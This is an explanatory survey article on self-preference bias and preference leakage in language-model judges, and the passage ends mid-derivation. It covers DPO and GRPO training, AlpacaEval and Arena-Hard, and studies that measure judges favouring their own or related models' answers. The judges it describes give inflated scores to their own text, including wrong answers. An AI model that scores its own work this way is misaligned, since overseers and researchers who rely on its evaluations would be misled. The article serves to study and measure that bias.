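# Self-preference bias and preference leakage between language-model judges and the models they score

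## How the same models come to write, label and score

People ask language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 for many things that have no single right answer, like a cover letter, an explanation of inflation, or a travel post about Hawaii. Testing whether a new model handles such requests better than an old one requires opinions about the answers, and human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. So from 2023 on, many developers had another language model evaluate the answers. This model, called a *judge*, reads the request with one or two answers and returns a score or a verdict.

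The strong models used as judges also write much of the text that newer models learn from. One model, or several versions from one company, can therefore write the training answers, choose which answers a new model should imitate, and score that model. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *Preference leakage* is the inflated score a judge gives a model that learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Both matter because many published claims that a training method works depend largely on a judge's evaluation.

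### Three jobs and one pipeline

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) names the three jobs. The *teacher* writes answers for another model to copy. The *critic* chooses between two answers, and its preferences become a training signal. The *evaluator* also compares answers, but it does so after training, on new prompts, and its preferences become the score reported in the paper. The critic and evaluator are both judges. The model being trained is the *policy*, and a policy that copied a teacher's answers is that teacher's *student*.

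Zephyr-7B, a small chat model from a team at Hugging Face, is a well-documented example. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model without chat training. Their training data came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by a teacher model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The student model trained on the full set made capitalization errors and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team then filtered the set down to about 200,000 dialogues and trained again. The first attempt shows how readily a student picks up its teacher's verbal habits along with its knowledge.

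The preference labels for the next stage came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The team paired the top-rated answer to each prompt with one of the other three at random, then trained Zephyr to favor the top-rated one. GPT-4 also graded the trained model. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 90.6% of prompts.

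No human annotators took part. GPT-4 labeled the training data and judged the chat responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the teacher, and the rival model also came from OpenAI. Some of the improvement is surely real, because Zephyr also beat the other 7B chat models in the comparison on four multiple-choice tests, which are marked against an answer key. It is harder to tell how much of the chat score is real, because every judgment behind it came from GPT-4, the same model that had labeled the training data.

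### What each training method does with the text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation. Given pairs of a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which means that it adjusts the policy until the teacher's answer, token by token, becomes more probable. The loss covers the whole answer, opening phrases and bullet points included.

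Preference methods use pairs of answers instead. The older recipe has two stages. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single score, so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the two stages collapse into one. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift satisfies

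$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}.$$

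Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one it rejected. The reference $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, so $\Delta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy has become to write the answer $y$ since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value for Zephyr, doubling the probability of $y_w$ and halving that of $y_l$ lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, so most of the push to widen the gap remains. The push is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

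The formula does not record who chose $y_w$ or why. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a critic model chooses it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that an AI's probability of preferring one answer replaces a human's, and that any bias in the AI judge can distort the training objective. Many people also use the name RLAIF for DPO on a critic's labels, as Sharma and colleagues did.

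In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the critic. It read a text with two candidate answers, and its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" served as a soft label. They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, and averaged the results. In a more direct variant, the critic rated one answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating served as the reward. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. To evaluate the results, people compared each trained summarizer with its starting point, a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They preferred the summarizer trained on AI feedback 71% of the time and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The critic and policy both belonged to the PaLM 2 family in that experiment, but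 the evaluators were human, so the result is strong evidence that AI feedback can produce gains that people notice.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works from scores. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, 64 in DeepSeekMath's own training, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The method then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

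and makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely, the others less. A bonus that a judge gives equally to every answer in the group disappears with the mean; only favoritism *within* the group can steer the policy. The reward can come from a reward model, as in DeepSeekMath, or from a judge, or from a program. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematics with tools, uses a rule-based verifier, and in that case no language model holds the critic's job at all. (Papers on reinforcement learning also use "critic" for a network that predicts future reward. GRPO does away with that network, which has nothing to do with judges.)

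### How a verdict becomes a win rate

Judges work in two main formats. In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In *pointwise* judging, it scores a single answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe drawbacks of both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while pointwise scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers, so careful evaluators ask in both orders or randomize the order.

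A pairwise *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to a rival's. If the judge returns a probability instead of a choice, the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Two benchmarks that report win rates dominate the literature on preference optimization.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answer to each and is also the judge. Comparing the baseline with itself gives 50% by construction, so the judge's own leaderboard entry cannot reveal self-preference. The raw win rate is also easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the verdict from which model wrote the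 answer, the difference in length, and how hard the prompt is. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions.

Length control does not remove the credit a judge gives for authorship. The regression keeps the term for model identity because that term is meant to capture quality, but it also includes any authorship credit, which is then counted as quality.

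Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, drew them from 200,000 user requests on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4 (version 0314). It first writes its own solution, then states its preference on a five-point scale, and it judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo also chose the prompts by scoring them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, though the team got a similar benefit when Meta's Llama 3 70B did the scoring.

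The defense of both benchmarks is that they track human votes. The length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking has a correlation of 0.98 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, and Arena-Hard's figure is 0.93 on its own set of 20 models. These high correlations rule out a judge that ignores quality. But a rank correlation over a wide range of models can be high even if the benchmark misorders models of similar quality, which are the ones a paper about a new training method usually compares. MT-Bench reached 0.90 on the same 20 models, yet Li, Chiang and colleagues scored its agreement with human voters at just 26.6% on a measure that gives credit only for pairs that both the benchmark and the voters separate with confidence.

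### Why GPT-4 held every job

GPT-4 was the best judge available in 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. When they padded answers with reworded copies of a list, the padding fooled GPT-4 in 8.7% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 91.3% each. A team that wanted the best available answers to copy, or the best labels, had reason to pick GPT-4 for those jobs too. Automated judging was also cheap, at about $20 to score a model on Arena-Hard. Once a leaderboard had fixed its judge, new entrants had to use the same one to get comparable scores.

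The overlap arose almost by default. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge, and that the models they scored included some trained on the outputs of GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

More recent work has loosened some of these ties. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) took its training labels from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Llama. It also replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1-mini as judge on both benchmarks and added GPT-5-mini as a second judge on Arena-Hard. The rival answers still came from GPT-4 models, so judge and rival remained in the same family.

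| Work | Teacher | Critic | Rival | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude | GPT-4 or Claude | text-davinci-003 | same model as critic |
| Lee and colleagues (summaries) | human writers | PaLM 2 | policy before reinforcement learning | human raters |
| Tang and Feng | none; policies were already chat models | Skywork-Reward-V2 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini |

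### Relatedness, and where it enters

A model can favor text from a related model as well as its own. Li, Sun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of *relatedness*. The two models may be the same model. One may descend from the other, because developers either fine-tuned it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's output. Or the two may belong to the same family, like the versions and sizes of GPT, which typically share a design and much of their original training data.

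On a pipeline like Zephyr's, relatedness can touch the final score at three points, and the errors do not all run the same way.

- **The evaluator wrote the rival answers**, as in AlpacaEval 2.0. If it overrates its own text, every challenger's win rate comes out too low. The order among unrelated challengers may well survive this, but a challenger that writes like the judge could lose less than the rest.
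- **The evaluator was the teacher**, or is related to it. The student has absorbed habits of wording and layout that the judge shares, and its score may come out too high. This is preference leakage in the strict sense.
- **The evaluator was the critic.** Training has pushed the policy toward whatever this judge likes, mistakes included, and the same judge then measures the result.

Sharma and colleagues chose the last arrangement deliberately and used the same prompt template for labels and final scores. They wanted to give AI feedback its best chance against plain imitation, and they state that their win rate measures how well a model fits the evaluator's preferences. That is defensible for their question, but a win rate used to estimate what people would prefer needs to be checked against a *reference judgment* from humans, an answer key or uninvolved models. Human votes are an imperfect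 measure of quality, since voters may also go by surface features, but they don't come from a model related to the ones being scored.

A little arithmetic shows what such a check has to find. Write a model's judged win rate as $H + e$, where $H$ is the rate human raters would give and $e$ is the judge's error. The gain that a paper reports for a training method is then

$$(H_{after} + e_{after}) - (H_{before} + e_{before}) = (H_{after} - H_{before}) + (e_{after} - e_{before}).$$

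The judge's random errors mostly average out over 805 prompts, to within a couple of points. An error $e$ that depends on which model wrote the response does not average out, because the same model is on the same side of every comparison. Adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the biased score. The reported gain is accurate if $e$ is the same before and after training, but if training on related text or labels increases $e$, the reported gain includes that increase.

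## Do judges overrate their own answers?

A judge's errors can depend on who wrote the text, and the simplest case is a judge scoring its own. The self-win rate is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. This rate alone can't prove that a judge overrates its answers, because a model that writes better answers should pick its own more often.

A judge's self-win rate, the share of competing answers it ranks below its own, depends on both how good its answers are and how it treats them, so separating the two takes some outside measure of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, unlabeled and in random order. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had a self-win rate of 99.4%, but the panel as a whole also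 ranked its answers first in 69.3% of judgments, against 17.5% for the runner-up. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, had a self-win rate of only 18.8%, though it placed its answers slightly higher than the other seven judges did.

### Marking against an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers: MATH500 (500 competition-style math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short Python exercises graded by running tests). Each of eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If the two verdicts named different winners, the pair also counted as a tie.

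More accurate models had higher self-win rates, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each of the three tasks. They were also better at picking the right answer when exactly one of the two was right. Most of the self-preference in the strong judges Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B was deserved. When only one answer was right and they chose their own on MATH500, it was the correct one 96.57% and 95.16% of the time, respectively. On the other two tasks, the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%.

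As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU when that answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Chen and colleagues call this *harmful* self-preference, and on these two tasks it was more common among stronger models.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose each of 100 pairs has exactly one right answer, and the judge wrote it in 96 of them. If the judge picks its own answer in all 96, and also in 3 of the remaining 4, then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it misjudged three quarters of the pairs in which its own answer was wrong.

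An answer key shows that the judge erred, but not why. A model that misreads a geometry problem while solving it will probably misread it again while judging. It will then mark any answer with the same mistake correct, whoever wrote it.

### Reference judgments for open-ended answers

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three uninvolved models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference judgment. It tested judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 500 prompts sampled from each of AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a German-to-English translation set. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three uninvolved models give those answers.

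A simple model lies behind the subtraction. Let $\delta$ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, and $b$ the extra credit the judge gives itself. The judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where an unbiased judge would do so with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average difference:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right].$$

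The same favoritism produces a smaller DBG score when one answer is much better than the other. With $b = 0.5$, the score is 12 points when the two answers are equally good ($\delta = 0$), but only 2 points when the judge's answer is far better ($\delta = 3$). This makes DBG scores from different pairings hard to compare.

Comparing a judge's scores with those of uninvolved models can reverse a finding of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the uninvolved models put it at 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated itself. Compared only with the 50.0% that Llama gave Qwen, Qwen's score would have looked slightly biased in its own favor.

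Other judges did overrate themselves, and the smallest did so the most. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a score of 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models make fairer judges. Wording also contributed to the bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in the same style, the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

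To check the reference judgment, the team asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People gave the large model a win rate of 63%, and the three models gave it 66%. But the human and model verdicts agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. That is good enough for estimating an average win rate, but it is a problem for any method that needs to know exactly which prompts the judge's own answer lost on.

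The two Chen teams' results can be reconciled with some algebra, though they seem to conflict. Stronger judges were more likely to favor their own wrong answers in the study that used answer keys, while weaker judges had the larger bias in the study that used reference judgments.

### Splitting the bias into two kinds of error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from four quantities, all for one judge against one rival.

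- **Acc** is the share of prompts on which the judge's own answer really is the better one, going by an answer key or a reference judgment.
- **SP** (self-preference) is the average probability with which the judge picks its own answer.
- **LSP** (legitimate self-preference) is the same average over only those prompts where its answer is better.
- **ILSP** (illegitimate self-preference) is the average over the prompts where its answer is worse.

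The bias is the gap between how often the judge picks itself and how often it should:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{SP} - \text{Acc}.$$

Every prompt is either a win or a loss, so SP is a weighted average of the two rates:

$$\text{SP} = \text{Acc} \cdot \text{LSP} + (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot \text{ILSP}.$$

Substituting this and collecting the terms in Acc gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot \text{ILSP} - \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - \text{LSP}).$$

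The first term is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its own answer even though the other answer is better. The second is the share on which its own answer is better but it picks the other. With invented values of Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.4 and LSP = 0.9, the first term is (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.16, the second is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.10. This judge picks its own answer on 70% of prompts, although that answer is better on only 60%.

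A judge that tosses a coin has an LSP and ILSP of 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. If the judge writes poor answers that should win only 8% of the time, its bias comes out at 42 points. That is almost the same as the DBG score of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which scores as the most biased judge in its series. If the coin-tossing judge wrote excellent answers instead, its score would be negative and it would appear to underrate them.

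This also removes the contradiction. Even a moderate ILSP adds a lot to a weak model's overall bias because the model loses often, while a strong model can have a very high ILSP and almost no overall bias because it seldom loses.

### The matched control

Roytburg and colleagues test whether a high ILSP depends on the judge having written the answer. They take a prompt on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's and look for another model whose answer to the same prompt also lost to that rival. The judge then compares this control answer with the rival's. The prompt's difficulty and the correct verdict are unchanged, but the judge wrote neither answer. The researchers subtract the probability that the judge picks the control answer from the probability that it picks its own, averaging over the controls when several models qualify.

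In the invented example, ILSP was 0.4. If the judge picks the control answer 35% of the time, only 0.05 of that ILSP is specific to the judge's own answers. Losses make up 40% of the prompts, so this excess affects 2% of all comparisons (0.05 × 40%), while total unearned credit was 16% (0.4 × 40%).

Guessing and self-preference affect a benchmark differently. A judge that guesses on hard prompts pulls every model's win rate toward 50%, which makes the models harder to rank but doesn't favor any of them. If the judge overrates its own answers, its model scores higher than equally good ones.

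Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier lines of experiments with this control, among them those of both Chen teams. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only about 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The other 89.6% was what the judge would have given to someone else's losing answer. (The abstract ties the 89.6% to the cases that stay significant, but the body of the paper and its tables support the reading given here.)

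That average covers very unlike cases:

| Judge | Task | Picks its own losing answer | Surplus over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MBPP+ | 15.3% | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
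| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model picks losing answers half the time, as a coin toss would, whether they are its own or another model's. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B picks other models' wrong solutions slightly more often than its own. On MMLU, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B picks its own wrong answers 62% of the time and comparable wrong answers from other models only about 43% of the time.

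Of the 54 judge-task combinations in the full table, 28 have a surplus significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. The larger models account for many of the clear cases. Qwen2.5-72B keeps a surplus on all three tasks with answer keys. Qwen2.5-32B keeps one on MMLU, MATH500 and AlpacaEval but not on code, and Llama-3.3-70B keeps one on MMLU and code but not on MATH500. The headline figure of 10.4% shouldn't reassure anyone who uses a strong judge, because it is an average in which many weak judges, some with a surplus below zero, offset a few strong ones with a surplus of around 20 points.

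### How good is the control?

The control depends on knowing which answers lost. For AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation, the same three uninvolved models as before determine this. Their judgments agree fairly well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is between 0.60 and 0.68), but they could still be wrong.

Mislabeled prompts can make a strong judge appear to favor itself when the control model is weaker. Suppose the labels are wrong on one prompt in five. If the judge truly wins 80% of its comparisons, 16% of all its comparisons are correctly labeled losses and another 16% are wins mislabeled as losses. Half of its supposed losses are then wins, and it is right to vote for itself on those. If the control model truly wins 40%, only one in seven of its supposed losses is really a win. The judge would therefore show a surplus of votes for itself even without favoritism.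 This could explain part of the residue on open-ended tasks, such as the 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B, but not the residue on MMLU, where the labels come from an answer key.

Strong models make few mistakes, so small samples are also a concern. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is based on 20 wrong answers, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The breakdown by rival helps show which results are solid. On MMLU, with 50 wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B has a positive surplus against all seven rivals, from 9.5 to 33.6 points. Llama-3.3-70B's average of −3.8 points on MATH500 means little because its results range from −31.7 against one rival to +15.7 against another.

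The hardest objection is that two wrong answers may not be equally bad. One solution may go wrong only in its last line while another is nonsense from the start, and a fair judge could be more tempted by the first. If large models' mistakes are more plausible than those of their controls, the large models will show a surplus that any competent judge would have given them. Conversely, GPT-4 could have a real self-preference despite the −17.8 if its controls wrote better summaries than it did. Those controls were newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1.

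Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter controls on the answer-key tasks. One kept only control answers that ended in the same wrong answer as the judge's, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. Averaged over the three tasks, the surplus was still 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, all more than three standard errors above zero. The other control used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. With this control, the surpluses were 2.1, 3.9 and 7.9 points respectively, and only Qwen2.5-72B's was more than two standard errors above zero. The evidence for real self-preference is therefore strongest for Qwen2.5-72B.

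The test also looks only at losses. A judge might favor itself by recognizing its own good answers more reliably than it recognizes those of other models, and the 10.4% figure doesn't measure this.

### Newer models on tasks that a program can check

Most of the judges in those experiments are from 2024 or earlier. Measurements on newer models appeared in 2026, and their results conflict.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned requirements that a program can check into yes-or-no questions for a judge. Some requirements came from IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and others from the unit tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They counted how often a judge passed an output that had failed the program's check. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for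 outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B. The GPT-5 figure should be read with caution, because a ratio of 20 could mean 40% against 2% or 4% against 0.2%. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

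The failures being compared also differ. GPT-5 presumably fails the hardest tests, where its judgment is also weakest, while a small model's failures are easy to spot. The matched control removes this confound. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after adjusting for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted this way. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53, which is consistent with no bias.

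One comparison of judging formats used IFEval and only open models. Self-preference was clearly worse when the judge chose between two answers, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than when it scored one answer or checked it against a list.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 on tasks that require calling software tools correctly. GPT-5.4 scored its own runs 0.012 higher than the scoring program did, and its error for four other models ranged from −0.024 to +0.034. Self-preference remains possible on one component, getting the sequence of calls right. The benchmark's control judge, GPT-oss-120B, is less neutral than a control should be because it also comes from OpenAI.

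### Newer models on open-ended answers

The medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges place the same answer, whereas Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge and change the answer. The measure is the average place an answer gets from the seven other judges, minus the place it gets from the judge that wrote it. The answer's quality is the same for all eight judges.

All eight models placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places out of eight on average. The self-win rates make it possible to work out where the answers actually landed:

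| Judge | Self-win rate | Own placing (average) | Others' placing (average) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them near the middle. The gap between Opus's ranking of its own answers and the other judges' ranking is much smaller, but it could hardly be larger because the others already placed Opus second on average. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that Opus judges itself more fairly than Sol does.

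Ranking also slightly inflates the measured gap. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, which lowers the average rank those answers get from other judges. If every judge promotes its own answer by $d$ places, each of the seven other answers drops by $d/7$ places on average, so the measured gap is $8d/7$. Correcting for this reduces the gap from 1.22 to about 1.07, which is still substantial.

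Whether a judge appears to overrate itself also depends on whether we compare its scores or its rankings. Terra is a harsh marker and gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but it still ranked them near the top. Someone who looked only at pointwise scores would wrongly conclude that Terra underrates itself.

This design has no measure of answer quality independent of the judges. Sol's answers may have strengths that the other seven judges miss, and the physicians' review that could settle this is still incomplete.

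*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. It measures how much more a judge favors a model than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges from other families. The result was +10.0 points for GPT-4o-mini judging itself and −3.2 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Length may account for much of that difference. The same-model comparisons use the six languages other than English, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average in all six. As a judge, it also favored long answers more than any other model in the study did. Llama-3.3-70B favored them nearly as strongly but wrote shorter answers, so its own answers did not benefit. Whether this counts as self-preference depends partly on the definition, because the judge gives its own answers credit that people would not, but it would probably give the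 same credit to any answer of that length.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of open-ended judging, covering 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers, and the team kept pairs with nearly equal scores. A judge showed self-preference if it chose its own answer in both presentation orders more often than it chose a given answer from an equally good pair by two other models. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, most strongly Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Nine significantly favored other models' answers, most strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19.3% against 42.2%).

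These results have some weaknesses. Two answers counted as "nearly equal" if their scores were within 0.25 points out of 10, but the two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average. Three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs about 80% of the time, on deliberately difficult cases. The baseline is also flawed. For pairs of answers from other models, it counts each answer in turn as the one to choose, so any preference for length or layout averages out. That preference still affects the judge's verdicts on its own answers.

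Even so, the negative results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that judges favor their own text. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers far more often than other models' wrong answers, but on open-ended requests, Mikhailov and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that it leaned slightly or clearly against its own answers. A correction estimated for a judge on one kind of task could therefore make its scores worse on another.

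## Do judges overrate models of their own family?

*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to score other models in its family higher than the quality of their answers justifies. A developer who worries that a judge will favor its own answers can switch judges, but the most convenient replacement often comes from the same company. On Arena-Hard, the judge and the baseline it compares other models with are both GPT-4 models, so the comparison is fair only if the judge has no family preference.

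The word "other" matters. Some studies average a judge's treatment of its whole family, itself included, and self-preference alone can make that average high.

### Judge scores set against human scores

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) estimated self-preference and family preference together. They gathered 5,364 answers from nine models (two GPT, three Claude, two Llama 3 and two Mistral) to 596 question-answering and summarization prompts. Three trained human raters scored each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. The nine models then scored the same answers with the same rubric.

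The team modeled the score that judge $j$ gives to writer $m$ for prompt $i$ on quality $d$ as

$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[m \neq j,\ F(m) = F(j)] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}.$$

Here $S_{idm}$ is the average human score. The term $\delta_j$ measures how strict or lenient the judge is overall, and the slope $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self term $\gamma_j$ applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term $\lambda_{F(j)}$ applies only when a different model from the judge's family wrote it, so the family term excludes self-preference. The constants $\alpha$ and $\eta_d$ account for the general level of the scores and the differences between the six qualities, respectively.

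If humans rate two answers equally, one from a model in the judge's family and one from a model outside it, the equation differs between them only in $\lambda$, the extra credit the judge gives its own family.

GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their family higher than the human ratings predicted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Judges' bias toward their own answers was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for the two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Llama's negative bias came mostly from faithfulness scores. Human raters saw little difference between the models in faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave answers lower scores for it, especially their own.

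These effects are numerically small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured a self-preference about as large as that gap, so it could determine which of the two models ranks higher.

The human scores are the weak point. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, averaged only 0.28. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but raters who give nearly every answer a high score will often agree by chance.

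Noise in the human scores can create the appearance of favoritism. Let $r$ be their reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real quality. The regression then underestimates the slope, at about $r\beta$ instead of $\beta$, and so it corrects for only part of any real difference in quality. If the judge's relatives write answers that are better than other models' by $\Delta$, the family term picks up the remainder:

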